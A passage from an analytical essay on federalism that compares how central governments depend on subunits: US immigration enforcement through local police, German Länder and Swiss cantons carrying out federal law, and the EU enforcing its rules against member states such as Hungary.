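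The ratio exaggerates the deputies' contribution, because they do immigration work alongside their normal jobs. They made more than 47,000 immigration arrests between January 2025 and August 2026, according to NPR's *Partnerships between ICE and local police surge, report finds* (2026). ICE made more arrests than that in August 2026 alone. But most agencies joined recently, and in some states deputies have become essential. They made 77 per cent of Wyoming's immigration arrests in April 2026 and close to half of Oklahoma's in June. About half of the deputies' arrests were in Florida and Texas.

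The federal government cannot order state and local police to join the 287(g) program, so it pays them. *DHS introduces program to reimburse 287(g) partner agencies for officer salaries* (Putman 2025) describes the first offer, which combined salary reimbursement with bonuses based on how many wanted people an agency helped arrest. Silveira and Rose report a newer stipend of $60,000 a year for each deputised officer. For 29,000 officers, that would come to about $1.7 billion a year.

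These payments matter most to small departments. A suburban Texas police department received $100,000 after one immigration arrest (Hinkle, Barer and colleagues, 2026, *A Texas Police Department Got $100K After a Single Immigration Arrest*). A sheriff's office in the state made 54 such arrests in about six months, mostly over minor traffic and vehicle violations, and received more than $205,000, or about $3,800 per arrest.

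The New York Times (2026) reported in July 2026 that arrests had roughly doubled from 1,000 a day earlier in the year, and that officials had told ICE to treat 2,000 a day as the new standard. *Inside the 'Shadow Surge' Driving ICE Arrests to New Heights* (Villagran, 2026) reports that the department counted nearly 51,000 arrests in August, about 1,600 a day. Arrests were higher than a year earlier in almost every state, and Republican-led states had offered their highway patrols and sheriffs to help.

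### The Minneapolis operation

The previous winter, the federal government had used a very different method, sending its own agents into the Minneapolis area. Operation Metro Surge began on 4 December 2025 and eventually involved about 3,000 agents, roughly five times the number of Minneapolis police officers. Minnesota, Minneapolis and Saint Paul sued, but a federal judge declined to halt the operation on 31 January 2026. State and local police did not try to stop the agents by force.

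On 7 January an ICE agent, Jonathan Ross, shot and killed Renée Good, a 37-year-old American, in her car. On 24 January two Customs and Border Protection officers killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse and also a US citizen. Officials called Pretti a domestic terrorist. He had brought a gun, but Biesecker and VanCleave (2026) report in *Alex Pretti's parents say federal government is shielding agents* that bystanders' videos showed only a mobile phone in his hand, and that no footage has emerged of him brandishing a weapon.

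The killings caused national protests. Trump replaced the operation's commander with Homan, who offered to move agents elsewhere if local governments gave ICE access to their jails or let it deputise their police. Homan announced the end of the operation on 12 February, and Trump replaced the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, the following month. Public anger probably did more to end the operation than local governments' refusal to cooperate, which predated it. Still, Homan's offer shows how much the administration wanted access to local jails.

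Metro Surge made few arrests for the number of agents it used. It made about 3,800 in ten weeks, or little more than one for each agent present at its peak, although some agents had other duties. Blair and Hausman calculate that street arrests in the Minneapolis area, even in their busiest week, were only about 15 per cent of the national total. Nationwide arrests fell somewhat after the killings, but quieter operations in the summer more than made up for the drop.

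### State investigations of federal agents

Minnesota can prosecute federal officers who commit crimes on its territory, but it needs evidence to do so. The FBI at first agreed to investigate Good's death jointly with the state's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, then excluded the state agency. After Pretti's death, federal officers kept state investigators away from the scene even though the investigators had a judge's warrant.

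The Justice Department gave Minnesota investigators a substantial amount of evidence in July, after months of refusing, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Feds quietly share evidence in Good and Pretti shootings with Minnesota investigators* (2026). By October it had stopped sharing evidence again, as federal prosecutors disclosed in court filings that Biesecker and VanCleave describe. The state's investigations were still open that month (Blume 2026, *Minneapolis ICE shootings*). *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti's Killers* (Sledge 2026) reports that whether to bring charges had become an issue in the election for county prosecutor.

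Prosecutors in Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, did charge another ICE agent for allegedly pointing a gun at a driver on a highway. In June the agent asked to move the case to federal court (Thompson 2026, *ICE agent charged in Hennepin County wants case moved to federal court*). If a case moves, county prosecutors still conduct it under state law, and the President cannot pardon a state conviction. But the judge must dismiss the charge if federal law authorised what the officer did and the officer did no more than was necessary and proper.

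The political scientist Nicholas Jacobs is more hopeful about these disputes. In *Federal power meets local resistance in Minneapolis*, he argues that federalism exposes national power to challenge and delay, though it does not block it, and that without federalism nobody in Minnesota would have had the standing to demand the evidence. The investigations partly support him. State officials kept pursuing the cases, but ten months after the killings the federal government still controlled much of what they needed.

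### The public-safety argument

The government argues that local refusal to cooperate puts people in danger. When a jail ignores a detainer, ICE has to find the person again, and officials say some of those released commit further crimes. Lauren Bis, a department spokesperson, said that officers need "a more visible presence" where local police will not cooperate. A street arrest can be riskier for everyone nearby than an arrest in a jail.

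The New York Times' *Trump blasts ‘sanctuary’ states, but many still aid deportations* (2026) found that all 18 states the administration had singled out cooperate extensively with ICE over people convicted of serious crimes. California's prisons have transferred nearly 13,000 people convicted of murder, sexual assault and other serious felonies into ICE custody since 2019. Monthly transfers rose sharply in 17 of the 18 states after Trump returned to office. The dispute is therefore mostly about people with minor offences, unproven charges or no criminal record.

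Some of the government's examples are weak. Officials criticised New Jersey's policies by citing the case of a man charged with sex crimes against a child, but Stateline found that he had never left jail. Neither side has compared later crimes by people released despite a detainer with those by similar people whom ICE took. That comparison would be better evidence. State officials also argue on safety grounds that immigrants will not report crimes to police who might help to deport them. The New York Times quotes Connecticut's public safety commissioner making this argument, but arrest figures cannot show whether it is true either.

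### Whether money can replace consent

The arrest data can be read as evidence that local refusal still works, because ICE makes far fewer jail arrests where states refuse detainers and needs many more officers to make up the difference. They could also mean that refusal only makes enforcement more expensive, and that Congress can fund it if determined to. In June 2026 Congress approved another $31 billion for ICE, plus $350 million to expand operations in places that refuse 287(g) partnerships.

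Both are partly right, but much of the new money is spent on local help in other states. That supports the broad version of the claim, since even a very well-funded ICE still seeks help from local police. But this dependence gives any particular state less protection, because the federal government needs help from enough police forces, not all of them. It can pay Texas and Oklahoma while sending its own agents to Minnesota.

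Some local cooperation is also compulsory. The anti-commandeering rule, which protects states from federal coercion, does not stop a state from compelling its own cities to cooperate, so a police chief in Texas or Florida who would rather stay out of immigration work may have no choice.

ICE's ability to operate without help from reluctant states depends on continued funding. The 2025 law funds the agency only until September 2029, and after that Congress would have to vote again to keep paying for the officers, detention beds and local stipends.

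## Germany and Switzerland, where regions carry out central law

The US federal government pays for local help with immigration enforcement because the anti-commandeering rule bars it from ordering that help. The German and Swiss constitutions do almost the opposite and oblige the subunits to carry out most central law with their own officials, an arrangement called executive federalism. The central government makes most of the law but has few offices of its own to apply it, so if being needed protects subunits anywhere, it should protect them in these two countries.

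### How a federal law reaches a German citizen

When a company wants to build a chemical plant in Germany, a federal statute on air pollution and noise sets the standards, but a Land official grants or refuses the permit. Under Article 83 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the Länder carry out federal laws in their own right unless the Basic Law provides or permits otherwise. Article 84 lets each Land decide which office handles the work. Saxony-Anhalt sends applications for large plants to a central office in Halle, while Hesse divides them among three regional authorities.

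The Basic Law also allows two other arrangements:

| | In the Land's own right (Articles 83 and 84) | On federal commission (Article 85) | Federal administration (Articles 86 and 87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the case | Land or local office | Land or local office | Federal office |
| Federal control | Checks legality | Checks legality and judgement, and can give instructions | Full |
| Examples | Pollution permits, benefits for asylum seekers | Student aid, nuclear safety | Customs, border police |

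For laws in the first column, the federal government can send a commissioner to a Land ministry to look for errors. The commissioner can inspect the offices below it only with the agreement of the ministry or of the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the 16 Land governments vote. If the Land does not correct an error, the Bundesrat decides whether it has broken the law, so the other Länder judge the dispute first. The loser can then go to the Federal Constitutional Court.

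Article 85 gives the federation much more control. In the 1980s North Rhine-Westphalia held up the licensing of a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the federal environment minister told it not to commission a further safety study. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1990 that the Land had to obey, even if it thought the instruction wrong. The project's backers still abandoned the reactor the following year, after long delays and steep cost increases.

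The Land governments also vote on the laws that their officials will apply. They have 69 votes in the Bundesrat, between three and six each. A federal law needs the Bundesrat's consent if, for example, it sets an administrative procedure that the Länder may not vary, or makes them pay for benefits to individuals. Before 2006, almost any federal rule about Land procedure required consent, and more than half of all federal laws needed it. A reform that year let the federation regulate procedure without consent if the Länder could adopt different rules, and the share of laws needing consent fell to around 40 per cent.

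The German federation would struggle to carry out its laws itself. It employs about half a million people, a third of them soldiers, while the Länder employ about 2.6 million and local governments 1.7 million. The tax offices of the Länder collect the federal share of income tax, much as Madison had expected American states to do. The Länder police forces have roughly 280,000 staff. The two main federal forces, the Federal Police and the Federal Criminal Police Office, have about 60,000 in total, and the Federal Police mostly guard borders, railways and airports.

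### Federal coercion

If a Land fails to meet its obligations under federal law, Article 37 lets the federal government take "the necessary steps" to make it comply. No federal government has ever used this power. Using it requires the Bundesrat's consent, at least 35 of the 69 votes, whereas a presidential decree was enough to remove Prussia's government in 1932. Constitutional lawyers generally think that the federation could withhold money, carry out the neglected duties at the Land's expense or send a commissioner with temporary powers, but that it could not abolish the Land or use the army.

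Article 37 also lets the federal government give orders directly to the Land's officials. Coercion would therefore work only if these officials, who had been working for the disobedient government, accepted the federation's orders as lawful.

Article 91 covers a graver danger, a threat to the existence or democratic order of the federation or a Land. If the affected Land cannot or will not deal with the threat, the federal government may take command of its police and those of other Länder until the danger ends or the Bundesrat tells it to stop. Luther Martin had complained of a similar federal power over the state militias, but in Germany the other Länder can end the takeover through the Bundesrat.

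Article 37 has never been used. This is weak evidence that it deters anyone, because no Land has openly refused to carry out federal law for long, and ordinary lawsuits have settled most disputes.

### Swiss cantons and their police

Article 46 of the Swiss constitution requires the cantons to implement federal law and requires the federal government to leave them as much freedom as possible in how they do so. Switzerland has no constitutional court that can strike down federal statutes, so the cantons depend more on politics to protect this freedom.

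The cantons also control most of the police. Cantonal and municipal forces have nearly 20,000 officers, while the federal police office, fedpol, has about 1,000 staff. The customs and border agency has several thousand more.

In the 1970s, after terrorist attacks in Europe, the Swiss federal government proposed a security police to protect embassies, airports and conferences. The cantons would have supplied roughly a thousand officers, and the federal government would have commanded them during an operation. Left-wing opponents feared that the government would use the force against demonstrators, and other critics disliked the idea of any federal police of this kind. On 3 December 1978, 56 per cent of voters rejected the law. Cantons now lend officers to one another under a joint agreement, and the army helps at large events such as the World Economic Forum in Davos.

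The Swiss federal government thus still needs cantonal police partly because voters rejected a federal substitute in a referendum. That vote, rather than the police themselves, prevented their replacement. The federal government's weakness was a political choice, as was the US federal government's during Prohibition.

### One law, applied in different ways

Several studies have found that cantons apply the same federal law very differently. *Le droit en action* (1982), by Jean-Daniel Delley and colleagues, examined limits on selling land to foreigners and found that cantons with large tourist industries tended to be more lenient. Länder and cantons may have an economic interest in weakening the federal laws they carry out, and the federal government may find it hard to detect when they do so.

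Asylum allows a cleaner comparison, because the federal government distributed applicants among cantons largely by population. Cantonal officials interviewed the applicants and a federal office decided their cases. In *Discriminating Decentralization* (2000), Thomas Holzer, Gerald Schneider and Thomas Widmer studied applications from 1988 to 1996 and found that an applicant's chances of asylum depended on the canton as well as on the case. The cantons thus influenced central decisions, but the people harmed were refugees who had no say in where they were sent.

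Geneva used its discretion in the other direction. In 2017 and 2018 it regularised about 2,400 undocumented residents under a hardship clause in federal law, with the federal migration office's approval. Zurich has about three times as many people but approved far fewer cases under the same clause.

Courts and federal funding limit this freedom. Federal law requires cantons to reduce health insurance premiums for children in low- and middle-income families. Lucerne excluded families with incomes above 54,000 francs, and in 2019 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that this limit was too low. The federal government can also withhold asylum payments from cantons that fail to carry out deportations.

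### Bargaining partners or branch offices

The argument that executive federalism protects subunits is that a centre has to leave some discretion to whoever does its work. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken made this argument about American states, but it should apply more strongly in Germany and Switzerland, where the regions carry out most central law. A ministry in Berlin or Bern that ignores the regions risks having its law applied slowly or loosely, so it consults them early and in many cases pays them.

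On the rival view, subunits that mainly carry out another government's laws become its administrative agencies. The German jurist Konrad Hesse described West Germany in 1962 as a "unitary federal state". The Länder had lost much of their own law-making power and gained a larger share in federal law-making through the Bundesrat. The political scientist Heidrun Abromeit went further in 1992, calling Germany a unitary state in disguise. Land premiers and their ministries gained from this exchange, but Land parliaments did not, because they have no vote in the Bundesrat.

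The German Länder used to plan and build motorways on behalf of the federal government, and federal politicians complained that some Länder were slow. A constitutional amendment of 2017 moved the work to a federal company, which took over in 2021. The Länder consented as part of a package that also gave them about €9.5 billion more a year. They were strong enough to demand this money, but they gave up the function, and each such deal leaves them with less to bargain over.

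It is also hard to tell how much of the Länder's bargaining power came from the federal government's reliance on them. The amendment required a two-thirds majority in the Bundesrat, so the Länder could have blocked it even if they had no role in building roads. Swiss cantons have a comparable legal power, since any eight of them can force a referendum on a federal law. They used it against a package of federal tax cuts that would have reduced their revenue, and voters rejected the package in 2004.

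Both views are partly right, because they concern different kinds of power. Land and cantonal governments have influence over how central law works because they are needed to carry it out, but this does little to preserve the subjects on which they can make their own laws. German Länder still legislate on policing and schools mainly because the Basic Law leaves those subjects to them.

### The election in Saxony-Anhalt

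These arrangements rely on subunits to carry out central law in good faith. Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party founded in 2013, has become strong enough in eastern Germany to put that good faith in doubt. It was the largest party in Thuringia's 2024 election, as Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *2026 Saxony-Anhalt state election* notes, but other parties formed the government there.

On 6 September 2026 the AfD won 43.8 per cent of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, more than twice its 2021 share, and 39 of the 83 seats in the Landtag, the Land's parliament. Chatham House's *The AfD’s victory in Saxony-Anhalt marks a turning point for Germany* (2026) calls the result a historic breakthrough. The Land's security authorities class the party's branch there as extremist. In October the AfD held the Landtag's presidency for the first time, according to n-tv's *SPD-Kandidat Willingmann scheitert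 bei Vize-Wahl im Magdeburger Landtag* (2026).

The Landtag is due to vote on a premier on 8 December 2026. The AfD's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, needs at least three votes from outside his party for an absolute majority, though he may win with fewer in a later round. Reuters' *Germany's AfD in push to appoint 1st-ever state premier in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026) reports that most other parties plan to support a single non-partisan candidate against him.

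**Police.** An AfD interior minister would command about 6,500 officers and could change their leadership and priorities, including how many officers protect an asylum hostel or a counter-demonstration. Criminal law would remain federal, and prosecutors would still direct investigations, although a Land justice minister can give prosecutors instructions. The Land also relies on police from other Länder at busy times. According to DW, they sent 1,800 officers for the election weekend, equal to more than a quarter of the Land's own force.

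Siegmund has said that he would replace civil servants who actively obstructed his government, and that his party had experienced people ready to take over (Brussels Signal, *Germanys AfD plans to replace hundreds of civil servants after election win*, 2026). A federal statute limits what he could do. A Land government can retire a small group of top officials at will, but most permanent civil servants keep their posts unless they commit a serious breach of duty. They must tell their superiors if they consider an order unlawful, but they generally have to follow it if the superiors confirm it. Federal law would therefore protect Saxony-Anhalt's officials from their own government. In the United States, by contrast, state officials are protected from the president because the state employs them.

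Germany has a federal domestic intelligence agency, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz (BfV), and each Land has its own service. In Saxony-Anhalt the service is a department of the interior ministry, so an AfD minister would supervise the people who had been watching the party. Siegmund has called domestic intelligence "politically directed" (Reuters, *German far-right party takes aim at domestic security services*, 2026). n-tv's *Verfassungsschützer wollen sich vor AfD-Regierung schützen* (2026) reports that security officials expected staff changes and feared that secrets could reach Russia.

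Within days of the election, the federal and Land interior ministers were considering how to keep some classified information from an AfD-run ministry, according to n-tv's *Innenminister wollen Geheimdaten-Schutz vor AfD prüfen* (2026). On 13 November the Bundestag passed an intelligence reform that permits limits on cooperation with an individual Land. Such limits require factual signs that cooperating would seriously harm "overridingly important" security interests of the federation or a Land, Bayerische Staatszeitung reports. Rhein-Zeitung's *Verfassungsschutz soll Kooperation mit Land begrenzen können* (2026) links the clause directly to Saxony-Anhalt.

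In Germany, the centre and the other Länder are preparing to withhold data from one Land, whereas in the United States it is the states that withhold data from the centre. A service in a Land of two million people gets much of its value from what the others share, so it would probably lose more than they would if sharing stopped.

The reform also makes the BfV less dependent on Land police. The agency could previously collect information but had to leave action to others. According to *Bundestag beschließt „Jahrhundertreform“ der Geheimdienste* (Rath 2026), it may now take its own "protective measures" against terrorism and espionage. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted for the law, the AfD and the Left opposed it, and the Greens abstained.

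The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, argued that if the agency discovers a planned bombing, it should be able to defuse or swap the explosives itself. Clara Bünger of the Left replied that the law would give an intelligence agency powers that only the police had held, ending the separation between the two that Germany adopted after the Nazi period. *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding 2026) records both arguments. Police are much harder to bypass than intelligence services, because a few thousand agents can watch selected suspects across the country but cannot answer its emergency calls.

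The interior ministers' conference has also dropped its unanimity rule. Agreement from 13 of the 16 Land ministers is now enough, so no single Land can block a decision. Dobrindt said he was thinking of a possible left-wing minister in Berlin as well as the AfD.

### If Saxony-Anhalt refused to carry out federal law

Suppose an AfD Land government told local offices to stop paying asylum seekers the benefits that federal law requires. The applicants could sue, and courts could order payment within days or weeks. If the Land ignored the courts, the federal government could ask the Bundesrat under Article 84 to find that the Land had broken the law. It could also seek the Bundesrat's consent to act under Article 37, for instance by sending a commissioner to instruct the benefit offices directly.

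Saxony-Anhalt has four Bundesrat votes. Even if the AfD governed all five eastern Länder outside Berlin, it would have 19 of the 69 votes, too few to stop the other Länder from approving coercion under Article 37 or to block a constitutional amendment, which takes 24. But the federal government could not use Article 37 simply because it considered a new government extremist, since winning an election does not itself breach federal law.

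A partial refusal would be harder to deal with, because a court would find little to condemn in an office that processes applications slowly or quietly stops investigating certain offences. Swiss experience suggests that large differences in how cantons carry out federal law can persist for years, even under governments that accept the constitution.

Courts also constrain the centre. In May 2025 the BfV classified the whole AfD as extremist, but in February 2026 an administrative court in Cologne largely granted the party's request for interim relief. The main hearing begins in March 2027, according to Bayerische Staatszeitung. The Constitutional Court could ban the party if the Bundestag, the Bundesrat or the federal government requested it, but many Christian Democrats, including Dobrindt, oppose seeking a ban.

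The AfD leads national opinion polls and hopes to win the federal election due in 2029. If it won, its interior minister would inherit the clause on limiting intelligence cooperation and the BfV's new powers, and could use them against Länder run by its opponents. A safeguard against one extremist Land may therefore weaken the other Länder's protection against an extremist federal government, though they would still have their police, officials and the Bundesrat.

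### Central digital administration

Germany is also trying to reduce its dependence on thousands of separate local computer systems. A 2017 law required all levels of government to offer their services online by the end of 2022, and they missed the deadline by a wide margin. To save effort, one Land was supposed to develop a service that the others could adopt, but many local offices could not connect it to their own software.

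The federal government responded by taking a larger role. It proposed replacing the Länder's separate user accounts with one central account. The Bundesrat refused consent to the bill in March 2024 but approved a revised version in June. In May 2025 a new coalition under Chancellor Friedrich Merz created a federal ministry for digital affairs and government modernisation. The coalition also planned a "Germany stack", a shared set of software and standards for proving identity, making payments and exchanging data. That October the cabinet proposed a single national system for registering cars online, work that some 400 local offices now do.

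A further project will connect official registers, so that an office can fetch a birth or residence record instead of asking the citizen for it. The federation and the Länder agreed on the system by treaty, because much of the information belongs to Land and local authorities. Under a 2021 law, authorities can use the national tax number to match records about the same person across about 50 kinds of register.

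These changes have so far come through bargaining, as one would expect from the broad version of the claim. The Länder also wanted many of them, because small towns struggle to hire programmers and building the same form 16 times is wasteful. A shared website does not replace the officials who inspect factories or decide disputed claims.

In simple cases, however, if a central system can check a car's insurance, collect the fee and issue the registration, the local office has no decision to make and nothing to withhold. Connected registers could also give federal agencies information they now have to request, depending on which searches the law permits. The Länder would keep their legal responsibility under Article 83, but a Land that had shut down its own system would need money, staff and probably several years to resume the work.

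## The European Union's reliance on member states and its own agencies

The German federal government depends on the Länder to apply most of its laws, but it commands an army and two large police forces. The European Union (EU) has neither. It employs about 60,000 people, about as many as those two German police forces, for a population of roughly 450 million. Its 27 member states command the soldiers and almost all the police, run most of the courts and collect the taxes. If having their own force protects subunits, the member states should be very safe from the centre and should also find it fairly easy to ignore common rules.

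### How the EU enforces its law

National officials apply most EU law. When a shipment of toys reaches Lisbon, Portuguese inspectors check it against EU safety standards, and the importer can challenge their decision in a Portuguese court. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Van Gend en Loos* (1963) that people can rely on European law directly before national judges, and in *Costa v ENEL* (1964) that this law overrides conflicting national law. A government that breaks EU rules may therefore lose in its own courts, and its officials then have to carry out the judgment.

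Enforcement through national courts works poorly when a government ignores judges or when victims cannot reach a court. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can then start infringement proceedings. It sends the government a formal letter, then a reasoned opinion, and sues in the EU's Court of Justice if the dispute continues. A state that loses must comply. If it does not, the Commission can ask the Court to fine it.

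Most disputes end before any judgment, but the Commission also has political reasons not to sue. Kelemen and Pavone (2023) found in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* that the number of cases the Commission took to the Court fell by 87 per cent between 2004 and 2018. They argue that the Commission's leaders held back because they needed national governments to support their proposals for new laws.

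Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets the other governments suspend a state's voting rights, but only after all of them agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. Poland and Hungary promised to protect each other, and the EU has never suspended any state's vote. The EU also cannot give orders directly to a disobedient state's officials, as the German federal government can under Article 37 of the Basic Law.

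### The asylum judgment against Hungary

After the refugee crisis of 2015, Hungary came to require asylum seekers to apply in person in two "transit zones" on the Serbian border. Few people could enter, and Hungary detained nearly all who did while it considered their cases. Police took other migrants to the far side of the border fence without an individual decision. Bódog (2026) explains in *Még idén megállapodna Magyar Péter a napi 1 millió eurós uniós kényszerítő* that a 2017 law extended these removals to the whole country. Police could then push someone into Serbia even if that person had arrived in Hungary by air, was a child or had been tortured.

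In December 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law on access to asylum, detention, appeals and removals. Hungary had closed the transit zones that May, after a different ruling, but most people now had to start their claim at a Hungarian embassy in Belgrade or Kyiv, and the removals continued. In February 2022 the Commission asked the Court to make Hungary pay a lump sum of at least €1.04 million and about €16,400 for each further day of delay.

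On 13 June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay a lump sum of €200 million and a daily fine of €1 million, with €900,000 of the fine for the asylum procedure and €100,000 for the removals. Barrett, in *Introductory Note to Case C-123/22, Comm'n v. Hung. (C.J.E.U.)*, calculates that the lump sum was over 191 times what the Commission had requested and the daily fine over 61 times. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hungary is ordered to pay a lump sum of 200 million euros* (2024), the judges' main reason was that Hungary was deliberately avoiding a common policy as a whole, which shifted the work and cost of asylum to other member states.

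Hungary did not pay the fines, and no bailiff can seize a government's assets for the EU, so the Commission deducted the fines from money it would otherwise have sent to Hungary. The EU's General Court had approved this method in a Polish case two weeks before the judgment. By 13 June 2026 the fines came to €930 million, according to Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel* (2026). At the same rate, they would have passed €1.1 billion in early December.

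Hungary could afford to keep the rules, since the daily fine adds up to €365 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of its economic output. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán also had a political reason to keep them, because opposition to migration was central to his appeal.

Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán in April 2026, but the new government did not quickly change the asylum rules either. Money.pl's *Węgry nie chcą już płacić. Premier zwrócił się do UE* (2026) reports that in July Magyar asked the EU to return the fines, arguing that member states' approach to illegal migration had changed. By September Hungary and the EU were considering whether Hungary could let two temporary migration laws lapse without softening its border policy. Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026) adds that experts doubted this would satisfy the Court.

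In November Magyar said he wanted an agreement by the end of the year that would also keep the southern border defended. On 2 December a Tisza member of parliament said the Commission could soon end the daily fine, but Brussels still insisted on full compliance with the rulings (Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026)). Almost six years after the first judgment, Hungary had not fully complied.

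### Withholding EU funds

The EU had more success withholding money over corruption. Under a 2020 regulation, member governments can suspend payments to a state whose failures in the rule of law put EU funds at risk. In December 2022 they froze about €6.3 billion for Hungary. A separate set of conditions held up roughly €10 billion from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, bringing the total to the equivalent of almost 45 years of the daily asylum fine.

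By the end of August 2026, Magyar's government said it had passed more than 100 pieces of legislation, many of them against corruption, and had met the conditions for the recovery money, according to Xinhua's *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds* (2026). In October, member governments released €4.2 billion of the other funds, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). Hungary had permanently lost most of the remaining €2.1 billion because EU grants expire if a state does not use them in time.

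The amount of money cannot fully explain this success, since the EU had withheld similar sums from Orbán for over three years and he had made only some of the changes it wanted. He also had leverage, because EU foreign policy usually needs every government's agreement. In December 2023, the Commission released about €10 billion to Hungary just before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block decisions on Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had met its conditions on independent courts, but Barrett describes the episode as effectively extortion.

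The change of government therefore mattered at least as much as the money. Magyar had campaigned against corruption and already wanted most of the reforms, but he largely shared his predecessor's aims on asylum. Poland offers some support for this reading. From 2021 it incurred fines of €1 million a day over its disciplinary system for judges, and the Court halved the daily fine in 2023, according to Telex's *European Court of Justice imposes €200 million fine on Hungary for failing* (2024). Poland made partial changes under that pressure, but the Commission released most of the country's frozen funds only after voters replaced the government.

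Withholding money puts much more pressure on states that receive a lot from the EU budget, such as Hungary and Poland, than on net contributors such as Germany and the Netherlands.

### What EU bodies can do themselves

Since the 1990s the EU has built up bodies that act on people and companies directly. Staff figures here are approximate:

| Body | Started | Staff | Can it act without national officers? |
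|---|---|---|---|
| Europol | 1999 | 1,500 | Only to analyse and share information |
| Frontex | 2004 | 7,000 border officers in early 2026, most on loan from member states | Hardly, because the host state directs its teams |
| European Central Bank (ECB), bank supervision | 2014 | Over 1,000 | Mostly |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) | 2021 | 170 prosecutors in member states | It can open cases, but national police make the arrests |
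| Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) | 2025 | Over 400 planned by the end of 2027 | Mostly, once direct supervision starts in 2028 |
| Commission, on large platforms and AI models | 2023 and 2026 | A few hundred | Mostly |

**Europol** collects data from national police forces and looks for links between their cases. The EU treaties reserve coercive measures for national authorities, so Europol's staff cannot arrest anyone, but its data holdings can still grow without any increase in its coercive powers. In January 2022 the EU's data protection supervisor ordered Europol to delete a large store of data on people with no established link to crime, and a new regulation that June let it keep much of the data. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has promised to more than double Europol's staff.

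Frontex, the border agency, has grown the most. In 2018 the Commission proposed a permanent corps, which EUbusiness describes as 10,000 EU staff with executive powers and their own equipment. The 2019 regulation set a target date of 2027 for the corps and allowed much of it to be seconded from national forces. *Frontex takes command* (2026) recounts that the armed Frontex unit von der Leyen sent to Greece in 2020 consisted of teams from individual member states.

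Frontex officers can check passports and carry weapons, but they work under the host state's instructions and need its permission to use force. If a state refuses a deployment the EU considers urgent, its neighbours may restore border checks against it, but Frontex officers would not enter without its consent. When the agency objected to Hungary's removals in January 2021, it could only suspend its own work there.

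In 2024 von der Leyen pledged to triple Frontex's standing corps to 30,000, according to Agence Europe's *EU visa policy, returns between third countries*. The Commission published its proposal on 27 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes major Frontex overhaul with bigger force, expanded powers* (2026) reports that the proposal would allow Frontex to buy, lease and co-own more equipment, and would create a force that could deploy within 24 hours. But 17,000 of the 30,000 officers would be reservists who keep working as national border guards until Frontex needs them, so more than half of the corps would normally remain at the member states' disposal.

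The Brussels Times' *EU border control* (2026) reports that the Commission wants €11.8 billion for Frontex from 2028 to 2034, about double its current allocation. Parliament and the member governments still have to agree to this. The EU's auditors doubted in 2021 that Frontex could manage its previous expansion. Tineke Strik, a Green member of the European Parliament, compared the Commission's direction with the US agency ICE.

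Frontex's dependence on its host states has done harm. The EU's anti-fraud office found in a 2022 report that Frontex had withdrawn a surveillance plane partly to avoid witnessing Greek officers pushing migrants back at sea. Frontex's director resigned that year. An EU force that could ignore the Greek government might have reported more of these abuses, but it might also have committed abuses itself.

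The European Public Prosecutor's Office investigates fraud against the EU budget and large cross-border VAT fraud. It had 2,666 active investigations at the end of 2024. Its prosecutors belong to their national legal systems and bring cases in national courts, but they take instructions from the office in Luxembourg. A justice minister cannot tell them to drop a case, and national police must carry out their requests. A government can avoid these investigations by not joining. Orbán's Hungary did so, although its handling of EU money was among the worst in the union. Magyar promised that Hungary would join.

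The EU has much firmer control over bank supervision. Since November 2014 the ECB has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, which hold more than four-fifths of its banking assets. It works in joint teams with national supervisors but makes the final decision. In 2018 it declared the Latvian bank ABLV likely to fail and later withdrew its licence. Because a bank without a licence cannot lawfully take deposits, the ECB did not need police to close it. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will supervise about 40 high-risk financial companies in a similar way, and national authorities will continue to supervise the rest.

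The Commission has fined companies for breaking competition law for decades. The Digital Services Act gave it similar powers over online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, the first fine under that law. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities still enforce most other AI rules. If a company blocks an inspection or refuses to pay a fine, the Commission still needs national police or courts, but large companies rarely do either because they want to keep selling in Europe.

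### A regulator or an unfinished state

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone thought this lack of force suited the EU. In *The rise of the regulatory state in Europe* (1994), he argued that the Commission expanded its influence through rules because it had little money. The EU budget is about 1 per cent of its members' income, whereas national, regional and local governments together spend nearly half of it. A limit on factory emissions costs the EU very little, since companies pay for the filters and national inspectors check them.

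In *The new European agencies* (1997), Majone argued that an agency without the power to give orders has to persuade people with accurate information, and may gain more influence by building a reputation for expertise than it would by issuing commands. Governments also have less to fear from such an agency, so they are more willing to create one.

In *State-building and the European Union* (2022), Daniel Kelemen and Kathleen McNamara argue that the EU's uneven development makes it unstable. They compare it with older states, whose rulers built armies and tax offices to fight wars and made common rules to create larger markets. The EU developed mainly through market-building, so it has powerful courts and detailed rules but little ability to tax or coerce. Its members abolished border checks among themselves without a common border force, and adopted a common currency without a common treasury.

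The timing of the EU's new powers supports Kelemen and McNamara's argument. The ECB took over bank supervision after the euro crisis, and Frontex first expanded substantially after more than a million people reached Europe by sea in 2015. But "unstable" may be too strong, since the EU survived both crises and its lack of police had little to do with Britain's decision to leave.

Majone's theory works best for companies, which need market access and usually accept a regulator's authority. It works less well for a government whose voters approve of it breaking EU rules, because better information from Brussels does not change what those voters want. Majone later argued that European integration, particularly the euro, had gone too far for a body with so little democratic support.

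### Protection and shelter for national governments

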